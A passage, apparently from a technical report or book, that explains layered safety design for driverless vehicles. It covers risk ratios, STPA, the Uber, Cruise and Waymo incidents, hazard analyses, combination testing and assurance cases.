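risk ratio = probability of a collision with the system / probability of a collision without it

A ratio of 0 means that the system prevents every collision, and a ratio above 1 means that it does more harm than good. The collisions that still happen with the system fall into two groups. Unresolved collisions would have happened anyway, and the system failed to prevent them. Induced collisions happen only because the system acted, for example when it tells a crew to climb into the path of an aircraft that would have passed safely above. If N collisions would happen without the system:

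risk ratio = (unresolved + induced) / N

Mid-air collisions are too rare for engineers to measure the system's effect by counting them, so they simulate large numbers of encounters, each with and without the system, and count how often the aircraft come within about 150 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically of each other.

The same calculation works for the shuttle's emergency brake. If one image in a million causes a false alarm, a shuttle stops unnecessarily about 131 times a year, and a fleet of 1,000 shuttles does so about 131,000 times. Suppose, as an invented figure, that another road user hits the shuttle from behind in one in 50,000 of these stops. The table uses two earlier examples, one in which fog affects both the planner and the checker, and one in which they fail independently.

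| Collisions a year in a fleet of 1,000 | Fog affects planner and checker | Planner and checker independent |
|---|---|---|
| Without the brake | 27 | 1 |
| With the brake: unresolved | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| With the brake: induced | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Risk ratio | 0.20 | 2.7 |

The brake's PFD is 0.1 in both columns. In the fog example, it prevents about 24 collisions a year and causes fewer than three. In the other example, only one collision a year remains to be prevented, but the false alarms continue at the same rate, so the brake nearly triples the number of collisions. Improving the planner and the checker can therefore turn a useful brake into a harmful one, even if its PFD stays the same.

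The designer could require two alarming images in a row before the brake acts. If this removes nine out of ten false alarms but delays braking enough to raise the PFD to 0.15, the risk ratios become 0.16 and 0.41. The brake is then worth having in both examples, despite its higher PFD.

Aviation analysts can count all mid-air collisions alike because nearly all of them are catastrophic. On the road, a rear-end collision is usually much less serious than hitting a pedestrian. If the designer counts each rear-end collision as a tenth of a pedestrian collision, the original brake's ratio in the right-hand column falls from 2.7 to 0.36. The assessment of the brake therefore depends on this weight, which the designer has to choose and justify.

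### STPA, step by step

The risk ratio shows whether a layer does more good than harm, but not how it causes harm. Engineers can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find out. Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the experiment with 27 anti-missile programs, developed STPA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats safety as a control problem, in which components that have not failed can still cause an accident by giving commands that are wrong for the situation.

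The analyst begins with the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the shuttle, the loss is an injury. One hazard is that the shuttle moves towards a person without enough room to stop. Another is that it slows too abruptly for those behind it to react, and a third is that it blocks an ambulance while stopped.

Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between components. The planner sends a path and a speed to the steering and brakes. The checker can reject the planner's path, and the emergency brake can override the speed. Each controller acts on a process model, its current picture of whatever it controls. The planner's process model consists of the object list, the map and the shuttle's own speed. The diagram also shows missing connections. In many designs, for example, the planner receives no information about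 why the emergency brake has stopped the shuttle.

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for situations in which it would be unsafe. There are four kinds of unsafe control action:

- The controller does not give a command that is needed.
- It gives a command that creates a hazard.
- It gives the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It ends the command too soon or continues it for too long.

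The table applies them to the shuttle at the crossing.

| Kind of unsafe action | Planner: set the speed | Checker: reject a plan | Emergency brake: brake fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not slow down for a pedestrian on the kerb | Accepts a plan that leaves too little room | Does not brake for a person in the path |
| Given, but unsafe | Moves off with someone lying in front of the shuttle | Rejects the only swerve that would miss her | Brakes for a radar ghost with a cyclist close behind |
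| Wrong time or order | Slows down only after she has stepped out | Rejects a swerve that the shuttle has already begun | Brakes when the planner is already steering around her |
| Wrong duration | Speeds up before she has reached the other side | Lifts the rejection because the tracker has lost her | Releases because she is now too close for the radar to detect |

Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about. The last entry in the table, for example, could occur after the emergency brake stops the shuttle just in front of a pedestrian who has fallen. She is lying too low and too close for the radar to detect, so the brake releases. She is not on the object list either, and the planner has no information about why the shuttle stopped. It calculates a path along an apparently empty road, and the shuttle moves off. Each component has done what its specification requires.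 The analysis therefore adds two requirements. The brake must report its interventions to the planner, and the shuttle must stay where it is until it has located everyone it detected shortly before, or until a person has checked.

The shuttle's fault tree omits this accident because it assumes that the shuttle hits someone only if the planner, the checker and the brake all fail. In this accident the brake worked, and the danger came from what happened next. An analyst could add a branch for this sequence, but only after thinking of it. Fault trees also represent timing and order poorly, since each event either happens or doesn't. An analyst using STPA checks for four kinds of unsafe action, and so would look for a brake that releases too soon or a rejection that comes too late.

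STPA does not produce probabilities. The table does not show whether the brake releases too soon once a month or once in a thousand years, so nobody can calculate a PFD or a risk ratio from it. An engineer may use STPA to identify fog as a reason for a wrong process model, but still needs test data to learn how often the camera misses someone in fog. The results also depend on the diagram. If the analyst leaves out the cyclist behind the shuttle, the unnecessary stop looks harmless. Combining the methods, as Voutzoulidis and Tigkas do for crewless ships, can provide both kinds of result.

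### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own automated driving system and an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software interpreted her.

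| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
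| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software discarded her track each time it reclassified her, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The planner and the emergency response both relied on the software's predictions, so neither detected a need to brake until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber was worried about false alarms, so the software suppressed braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision required more than a set amount of it. During that second, the car travelled about 19 metres while the software checked whether the danger was real and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert her. The software was also designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, not just to soften the impact. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded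 an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car was still travelling at about 63 kilometres per hour when it hit the woman.

The Volvo had its own emergency brake, with a radar and camera independent of Uber's software. Uber's system switched this brake off whenever the car drove itself. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for deciding between two braking commands. In Volvo's simulation of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the Volvo's emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three.

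Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at the top of the speed range the pedestrian function was designed for. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard XC90 it used either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. The factory braking system would probably have prevented the death or at least made it less likely.

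The operator was the last layer. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before the impact, whereas an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also describes her behaviour as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it rarely fails. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. The company filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

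Complacency can make an operator a much less effective layer of protection. Suppose an operator misses one hazard in ten when attentive and all of them when looking down. An operator who looks down 34% of the time then misses 0.66 × 0.1 + 0.34 × 1 = 41% of hazards. An analyst who assumed a PFD of 0.1 would underestimate this layer's probability of failure by a factor of about four.

Uber's software depended on the operator to intervene, the operator was relying on the software, and the factory brake, which depended on neither, was off. Uber later changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo to set rules for which braking command takes priority, so the factory brake could stay on. It removed the one-second suppression of braking, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an impact, and made the software keep an object's track when its classification changes. It also returned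 to using two operators per car and installed a system that alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

Uber reported that removing the suppression had not led to more false alarms, which suggests that the delay had little benefit. But by then the company was testing at no more than 40 kilometres per hour on a one-mile loop. False alarms would be more dangerous, and perhaps more frequent, at the higher speeds of its earlier tests.

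### San Francisco, October 2023

The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the investigation included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combines the two accounts into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

As the pedestrian crossed the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi accelerated from about 9 to 22 kilometres per hour while she was still in front of it, because its learned model predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. She then stopped in the next lane, where a human driver hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. She was 6.6 metres away, and immediate braking would have prevented the collision. The robotaxi sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 30 kilometres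 per hour. Because the planner had relied on its prediction and accelerated, the emergency response had less room to brake than it needed.

The software had lost track of the woman about two seconds before the impact and recognised her only intermittently after that. The car braked because the software had detected, but not identified, something in the road ahead. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started to pull over and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

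The insurance news site Carrier Management (2024) summarises the three errors that Exponent found behind this decision: the car had the wrong location for the woman, the point of impact and itself. The collision detector had registered a side impact. The decision to pull over and the manoeuvre itself both relied on this information, which placed nobody under the car. The two functions that limited the harm used simpler information. One detected occupied space, and the other detected a spinning wheel and stopped the car. Without the wheel monitor, the robotaxi might have continued for up to 30 metres.

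Pulling over also prevented a human layer of protection from acting. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet. By then the car was already moving. If it had waited even ten seconds after stopping, they could have told it not to move.

Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis influenced the design. Cruise's cars had blocked traffic several times that year, and a car that pulls over quickly avoids doing so. This is plausible, but neither of the investigation's reports examined why engineers chose to have the car pull over immediately. The reports are also limited as evidence, because Cruise paid for both and the published version of the technical analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that they show the company in the best possible light.

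In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, the company said the collision detection subsystem could make a car pull over when it should stay still, and that this could happen after the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. The accident that led to the recall was the first in which a Cruise vehicle had injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles, so the company had no road experience of how pulling over would work after such a collision.

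Waymo, a competitor, handled a later collision differently. After one of its cars hit a student in Santa Monica in 2026, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. NTSB reports that a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The student had minor injuries and had already walked away from the car, so this was much easier to handle than the San Francisco collision. But the order was right, since the car stopped and a person assessed the scene before it moved again.

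### San Francisco, December 2025

Waiting for a person works only if someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for replies.

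*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car can stall several times, so the number of cars was probably lower. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In January, Waymo had told the state regulator only that this happened in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

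Every car in the fleet depended on a design assumption that someone would answer its requests for help promptly, and in the blackout that assumption was false. The cars do not seem to have misread the road, as the car in Tempe did. Requests from different cars are normally largely unrelated, but the blackout made many cars uncertain at once and overloaded the people who were supposed to resolve the uncertainty.

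A queue of this kind forms suddenly once requests arrive faster than the remote assistants can handle them. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car. Suppose each request takes an assistant two minutes, so the team can handle 35 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. At 40 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask for help waits almost nine minutes. The handling time and request rates in this example are invented.

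The surge also affected another layer, the hotline that firefighters and police use to reach Waymo when a car is in their way. Waymo told the city's hearing in March 2026 that the number of requests had delayed answers on this line too. The cars were therefore most likely to block a street when it was hardest to get them moved.

Experts differ on what went wrong. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, sees a weakness in the concept of the minimal risk condition and wants the industry's definition to include a minimum standard that any such stop must meet. Both points seem right. More staff would have shortened the queue, but a car that stands in a junction until someone answers has no acceptable fallback of its own. The shuttle's designer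 could set a time limit after which the shuttle pulls over if the space beside it is clearly empty.

Waymo paused its service during the outage and told its cars to park. It then began sending the whole fleet information about power cuts so that cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively". At the hearing, it also mentioned more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Fewer requests from the cars will reduce the remote staff's workload, but the cars will have to make more decisions without human help.

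A case from Austin, Texas, shows that asking a person for help can create the danger. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car approaching a school bus on the morning of 12 January 2026. Children were boarding, and the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped, as Texas law requires, and asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Several human drivers also passed the bus illegally, most of them before the agent replied.

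When the investigators published this account in March 2026, they had not yet determined why the agent made the mistake. In STPA's terms, the agent gave a command that created a hazard, and nothing in the car's design stopped that command from replacing a correct stop with an illegal manoeuvre. The car could accept any answer that keeps it stationary, but require a second agent to confirm an answer that lets it pass a school bus. During a blackout, that second confirmation would lengthen the queue for remote agents.

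## Why safety concepts grow so large

Adler and Kläs warned in their 2022 article for KAN that even the simplest safety concepts can become very extensive when engineers automate complex tasks in complex surroundings. A safety concept is the full set of safety requirements and measures for a function, with the reasons they suffice. The shuttle's concept might begin with a single rule that it must brake for anyone in the way. The designers then have to decide what counts as being in the way, how the shuttle recognises a person in rain or at dusk, what it does when a camera is dirty, and what happens if the planner is already steering around the person.

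### Counting the combinations

The number of possible situations grows quickly as designers describe scenes in more detail. As a rough example with invented categories, suppose they describe each scene by eight attributes: weather, light, road surface, road layout, traffic, and the pedestrian's position, movement and appearance. If each attribute has five possible values, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 situations.

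The shuttle may meet any of these situations with some of its equipment impaired. In a car with an attentive driver, a faulty function is usually switched off and the driver carries on. A driverless vehicle needs a planned behaviour for every degraded state. Five layers that can each be working, degraded or failed have 3⁵ = 243 states. Multiplied by the number of situations, that makes about 95 million combinations, which would take an engineer about 180 years at one minute each, working day and night.

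This count leaves out the ways the software can misread a scene. It can miss the pedestrian, misjudge her position, predict the wrong movement or report someone who isn't there. The count also leaves out interactions between layers. Five layers form 10 pairs, and seven form 21. For each pair, engineers have to check whether both layers rely on the same input, whether their commands can conflict, and whether one changes the demands on the other.

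Each layer that relies on AI software also needs its own training data, tests and uncertainty estimate. It may need a monitor too, which may itself use a learned model.

Most of the 95 million combinations need no separate analysis. Some cannot occur, such as heavy rain on a dry road, and many others require the same response. For example, if the shuttle has to stop as soon as any layer has failed, one rule covers 211 of the 243 states, and 12.5 million combinations remain. The stop itself still has to be safe wherever it happens.

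It is much harder to know which differences engineers can ignore. For example, they may not realise that the colour of a coat matters until they discover that a pale one is hard to detect in low sun. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) write that triggering conditions are difficult, if not impossible, to predict when they arise from complex interactions between the system and its surroundings, and they expect that some will always remain unknown. Engineers therefore need a reason for every group of combinations they leave out, and these reasons also become part of the safety concept.

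### From "do not hit pedestrians" to a number

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. It attributes this gap to three causes. The surroundings and the system itself are both too complex and changeable to describe completely. The third cause is that the system takes over decisions that people used to make by judgement, without having to write down how.

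*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification of a component's safety requirements, but that rules can only partly define a category such as "pedestrian". With machine learning, engineers can train a network on pictures of pedestrians without defining what a pedestrian is. According to Burton and colleagues, this moves the difficulty to demonstrating that the learned behaviour matches the intention.

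*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows how engineers break down such an intention. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians and exists only in a simulator. When its radar detects an object ahead, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian there, and the car brakes if it finds one. The first four rows of the table follow SMIRK's requirements. The last row is an example from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the method used for SMIRK's safety case.

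| Level | Requirement | What the requirement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Do not hit pedestrians | – |
| Braking system | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | Slowing down early for someone at the kerb |
| Perception component | Identify the pedestrian once the radar shows less than four seconds to a collision | People the radar has missed, and people who suddenly change direction |
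| Performance | Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | Which people the software misses, and for how long |
| Detection box | Draw a box at most 10% larger than the smallest one that contains the whole pedestrian | Pedestrians who get no box |

An engineer can measure the size of a box, but the size requirement applies only to boxes that the detector produces. A detector that never reported anyone would meet it. Engineers therefore have to combine the requirement with a limit on missed pedestrians, which has its own weaknesses.

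SMIRK also limits misses across series of five consecutive images, which the camera takes in about half a second. In 99% of these series, the software may miss the pedestrian in at most one image. If misses were independent, a detector at the 7% limit on the miss rate would achieve this in only about 96% of series, so it would have to miss less often. But the requirement doesn't limit misses in the remaining 1% of series, where the software could keep missing the same person until the car hits her.

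The meaning of "pedestrian" also narrows. SMIRK's requirements cover only people who are upright, so they would exclude the woman lying on the road in San Francisco. The training pictures come from a simulator whose catalogue has no female road workers and no girls.

One requirement for the braking system leads to two for the learned component, ten for its performance and robustness, and 20 for the training and test data. The safety case refers to 34 documents, data sets and other items. All this work covers a single-lane country road in ideal conditions, with clear daylight, the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

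The braking system also needs protection against braking unnecessarily. SMIRK's developers rated such braking as hard for the driver to control, so they added a "safety cage" that can block the brake command. Part of the cage is a second learned model, which checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. If an image of a real pedestrian does not resemble that data, the cage may block necessary braking. Engineers therefore have to test the cage for this error too, which is more dangerous in a driverless shuttle because no driver can brake instead.

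### What published hazard analyses have counted

Companies rarely publish their hazard analyses. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) is an exception. It covers a vehicle that follows a maintenance vehicle along the hard shoulder of a German motorway at about 10 kilometres per hour, to shield road workers from traffic. The vehicle has no driver in automated operation, but its task is about as simple as driving on a public road can be.

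In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018) used a database to generate every combination of scene, malfunction and operating mode. They applied guide words such as "nonexistent" and "too large" to 16 functions and found 37 malfunctions. Combining these with about 145 scenes produced 5,328 events for each of four operating modes, or 21,312 in all. Automatic filters left 1,462 relevant events, of which experts classed 750 as hazardous.

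The table compares this with the published results for other vehicles. The figure of 59 scenarios comes from *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017).

| System | Intended surroundings | What the analysis produced |
|---|---|---|
| Protective vehicle, generated list | Motorway hard shoulder, about 10 km/h | 1,462 relevant events, 750 of them hazardous |
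| Protective vehicle, expert analysis | Motorway hard shoulder, about 10 km/h | 59 hazardous scenarios, 17 safety goals |
| SMIRK | Empty country road, up to 70 km/h | 2 kinds of hazard, 33 requirements |
| Depot vehicle | Depot, up to 40 km/h | 8 hazards, 2 speed ranges, 2 traffic situations |
| Continental's fully automated vehicle | Public roads | 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions, 129 unsafe scenarios |

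The depot figures come from *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026). The last row comes from *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017), which applied STPA to a development project at the supplier Continental.

These numbers are a poor measure of how dangerous or complex each vehicle is. A car for public roads faces more kinds of danger than the hard-shoulder vehicle, yet its list is shorter than that vehicle's 750 events. The counts differ mainly because some analysts divided the problem more finely than others. One of Continental's safety constraints requires the vehicle to receive correct data at all times while driving. Engineers would need many more requirements like SMIRK's to make that constraint testable.

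A filter can also remove events that should stay on the list. Following ISO 26262, Bagschik and colleagues removed events that combined two or more malfunctions or breaches of the vehicle's operating limits, such as a perception malfunction in weather outside the permitted range. They note that the number of relevant events would grow considerably if they considered two or more malfunctions together. But these combinations can defeat several layers at once.

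Degraded states and changes of mode account for much of the protective vehicle's safety concept. Five of its 17 safety goals concern switching between modes or displaying the current one. If the display is wrong, the vehicle might enter the motorway lane unexpectedly. Before the project, its experts underestimated how much work the control logic and the display would take. They needed several rounds of analysis and still found it hard to cover everything.

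### Narrower conditions and coarser groups

Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) is the most direct way to shrink a safety concept. The protective vehicle was originally supposed to use the motorway's right-hand lane to get around obstacles, but its developers dropped this feature because it was too difficult for the project's resources. In the illustrative count, allowing two values instead of five for three of the eight attributes reduces the number of situations from 390,625 to 25,000.

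The vehicle can then do less, and the design must ensure that it stays within its limits. *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of a Swedish research project with Volvo and several suppliers, lists four ways to ensure this. Designers can build a limit into the function, such as a maximum speed, or define other conditions in advance. The vehicle can also check conditions before a trip or monitor them with sensors during the drive. Anything that may change on the way, such as fog, requires monitoring, so a speed limit simplifies the safety concept more than a ban on driving in fog does.

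Engineers can also group similar situations and analyse each group once. Bagschik and colleagues classed weather as either within or outside the permitted limits. With two values for each of the shuttle's eight attributes, only 2⁸ = 256 situations would remain. But one group may contain both harmless and dangerous cases. If low sun falls within the permitted weather, for example, the analysis treats a shuttle driving towards the sun the same as one driving away from it. Bagschik and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that no hazardous event has been missed because of the grouping.

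Groups of driving situations can also be too small. ISO 26262 forbids overly fine divisions, because splitting "driving in rain" into 50 rare situations could give each one a lower risk rating without changing the total risk. The best group size therefore depends on the effect on risk ratings as well as the amount of work.

### Testing combinations

Engineers can keep the detailed categories but test only some of the combinations. Combination testing requires every pair of values, or every group of three or four, to appear in at least one test. For the shuttle, 28 pairs of attributes have 25 value combinations each, which makes 700 value pairs. Each test covers 28 of them, so the theoretical minimum is 25 tests, and a few more are needed in practice. Covering every group of three values takes at least 125 tests.

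*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of software failures. It warns that larger combinations can still cause failures that such tests miss. For example, a detector might fail only when low sun, a pale coat, a wet road and a partly hidden pedestrian occur together, and tests that cover every pair of these conditions may never combine all four. The 90% figure also covers software failures in general, so it is weak evidence about a detector trained on images.

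*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng et al., 2021) applied the method to the Apollo driving software. The tool first excludes impossible combinations, such as a left turn on a straight road, then chooses the scenario that covers the most untested pairs. In the tests, Apollo sometimes failed to make a simple right turn and sometimes hit crossing pedestrians. The tool won a competition against more than 110 teams.

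The simulator can give the driving software a correct list of objects, so these tests mainly examine planning and could not reveal that the shuttle's perception had missed a pedestrian. Each scenario also stands for a range of conditions. The tool's "cloudy" category, for example, includes any fog setting from 0 to 0.3, so a test at 0.1 counts as covering the category even if the software fails at 0.3. Li and colleagues rightly call the resulting completeness "relative". Combination testing is good at finding unexpected failures with few tests, but running each scenario once cannot show how often the software fails in it.

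### A risk budget in place of a list of situations

Warg argues that listing all operational situations is both "intractable and unnecessary". The ESPLANADE project instead proposed a quantitative risk norm, which sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injury, severe injury or death. Engineers then divide all possible incidents into types and give each type one safety goal with a maximum frequency. The goals satisfy the norm if, for every class of consequence c:

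f₁ × s₁(c) + f₂ × s₂(c) + … ≤ budget(c)

Here f₁ is the permitted frequency of the first incident type and s₁(c) is the share of those incidents that have consequence c.

Suppose the norm allows one death and ten severe injuries per 100 million hours, and the shuttle has two types of incident: hitting a person at up to 20 kilometres per hour, and doing so at a higher speed. Suppose also that 1% of the slower collisions are fatal and 10% cause severe injury, while 20% of the faster ones are fatal and 50% cause severe injury. The designers could then permit 40 slow and three fast collisions per 100 million hours. This adds up to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 death and 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 severe injuries, which is within both limits.

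The list of incidents is complete by definition, because every collision with a person happens either at up to 20 kilometres per hour or faster, regardless of fog or what the pedestrian was wearing. This is an advantage over a list of 750 events, which nobody can prove complete. Different versions of a vehicle can also share the same norm.

But engineers have to consider the situations again when they show that the shuttle meets its goals. Warg acknowledges that the method moves this analysis into the design of the solution. Designers can then choose a behaviour that makes many situations harmless, such as driving slowly near crossings, but they still have to know how often the remaining ones occur. The quantitative method of Werling and colleagues at BMW requires the joint distribution of all the parameters that describe a scenario. For the shuttle's eight attributes, a complete table would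 have 390,625 probabilities. Engineers also need good accident data to determine the shares of severe and fatal injuries.

### Fault trees and contracts for each component

Engineers can also contain growth by dividing the system rather than the situations. In a component fault tree, each component has its own small fault tree, which shows how internal faults and input errors lead to output errors. Engineers connect these trees in the same way that the components are connected. If a supplier replaces the shuttle's camera, engineers revise the camera's tree and recalculate the result, but they don't have to change the brake's tree. The number of trees then grows with the number of components instead of the number of combinations.

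This works well for causes inside a component, such as a broken lens. But fog affects the camera, the lidar and the checker at once, so engineers have to add it as a shared cause in several trees. If each supplier includes its own independent "fog" event, the calculation contains the same error as multiplying average PFDs.

Contracts between modules separate the work in a similar way. A contract states what a module guarantees and what it assumes about the others. The detector's contract might guarantee a maximum miss rate as long as visibility exceeds 100 metres and the lens is clean. The planner's engineers can rely on this guarantee without analysing the network. ConSerts apply the same idea while the system is running. Warg reports that ESPLANADE used contracts to support continuous product updates and make it easier to prove that a set of detailed requirements is complete.

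A contract covers only what its writers thought of, so the semantic gap remains. It can also hide an interaction between modules that both meet their contracts. In Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli's simulation, for example, further training of the driving network made the monitor less effective. A contract that required only a minimum level of safety from the network would not have revealed this. Contracts therefore reduce repeated work on individual modules but cannot replace tests of the modules together.

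### Causal models of the surroundings

In a causal Bayesian network, every arrow runs from a cause to its effect. If each of the shuttle's eight attributes depends directly on at most two others, the joint distribution needs at most 800 independent probabilities instead of 390,624, because engineers only have to describe each attribute for the 25 combinations of its two direct causes. Road surface, for instance, depends strongly on the weather but hardly at all on the colour of someone's coat.

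*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) shows why the direction of the influences matters. In its worked example, a camera-based detector misses fewer objects in bright scenes because these mostly occur in good weather, which improves detection. Brightness itself makes detection worse. Brightening the images, as the correlation alone would suggest, therefore raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while the medium brightness suggested by the causal analysis lowers it to 5.39%.

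They also compared a causal network with a fault tree for a system with two sensors. The fault tree treated traffic density and hidden objects as independent, although dense traffic hides more objects. It predicted that the combined system would never miss an object if traffic were always light. The causal network predicted that misses would become only 3.6 times rarer, partly because it allows for errors whose causes are not in the model. The data did not come from a real perception system, so the comparison shows how the methods differ but not how large the difference is on the road.

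The reduction from 390,624 probabilities to 800 depends on leaving out influences. If low sun and pale coats cause failures only together, the network has to include both as causes of the detector's errors. Gansch and colleagues recommend that experts draw the arrows and that engineers learn the probabilities from data. This is sensible because data alone may not be enough to identify causes, but the experts can still forget a condition. Causal models seem most useful for choosing which combinations to test and which measures to try. Engineers need evidence from real driving before they can base a PFD on these models.

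### The case against another layer

Adding a layer is a natural response when engineers find a weakness through analysis. In the illustrative count, a sixth layer adds five pairs of layers and triples the number of combinations to about 285 million. Burton and McDermid call a failure systemic if it arises from interactions between components or with their surroundings. Analysing each component separately may not reveal such a failure.

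Even adding a human driver as a layer of protection creates new hazards. Warg describes three that can occur only when a vehicle and its driver hand over control. Each may act as if the other is driving, one may have to take over without being ready, or the handover may stop partway. A second perception channel can lower the demands on each learned component, but Burton and colleagues point out that it also requires many more components and costs more.

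More combinations do not necessarily mean more risk. An independent sixth layer with a PFD of 0.1 prevents nine out of ten of the remaining accidents, and its interactions with other layers may cause far fewer accidents than it prevents. Engineers can easily calculate this benefit in advance, but they have to find the interactions before they can estimate the harm. The argument against adding a layer is therefore strongest when the layer interprets the surroundings and can override others, like a brake that responds to objects the radar has falsely detected.

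A layer that only limits what the vehicle can do may make the rest of the safety concept smaller. Stolte and colleagues had to keep a protective vehicle off the motorway lane under very strict requirements. ISO 26262 grades such requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and at first the sensors, the control logic and the steering all had to meet high grades. The team then limited how far the automated system could turn the wheels, so that if the vehicle left the hard shoulder, it would do so more slowly and give other drivers more time to react. The steering limit had to meet grade D, but the requirement to stay behind the lane marking dropped to grade B.

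The limiter doesn't need to recognise the lane marking, the weather or other vehicles. It suits a vehicle that follows the hard shoulder at 10 kilometres per hour, but not a shuttle that has to turn at junctions, which needs larger steering angles than the limiter allows.

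## How the whole set of layers is argued to be safe

Before the shuttle carries passengers, someone has to decide whether its safety concept is good enough. No inspector can check every one of the millions of combinations of scenes and equipment states, so developers argue for the concept in an assurance case, also called a safety case. Adler and Kläs recommend assurance cases in their article for KAN because these suit new technologies with which nobody has enough practical experience yet.

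### A small assurance case for the shuttle

In an assurance case, engineers support a top claim with more specific claims. Each reasoning step holds only under certain assumptions, and every claim they don't break down further needs evidence.

In the earlier shuttle example, a pedestrian steps out dangerously close ten times a year, and the planner, the checker and the emergency brake have PFDs of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.1. The top claim is that one shuttle hits at most one such pedestrian in 10,000 years of operation, provided it stays on its route and within its operational design domain (ODD).

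| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At most ten pedestrians a year step out dangerously close | Video from the crossings | People don't become bolder once they know the shuttle stops |
| The planner fails on at most 1% of demands | 300 test demands without a failure | The tests match the route's weather, light and people |
| The checker fails on at most 1% of demands | 300 test demands without a failure | The shuttle measures its own speed correctly |
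| The brake fails on at most 10% of demands | 30 test demands without a failure | Nothing covers the radar |
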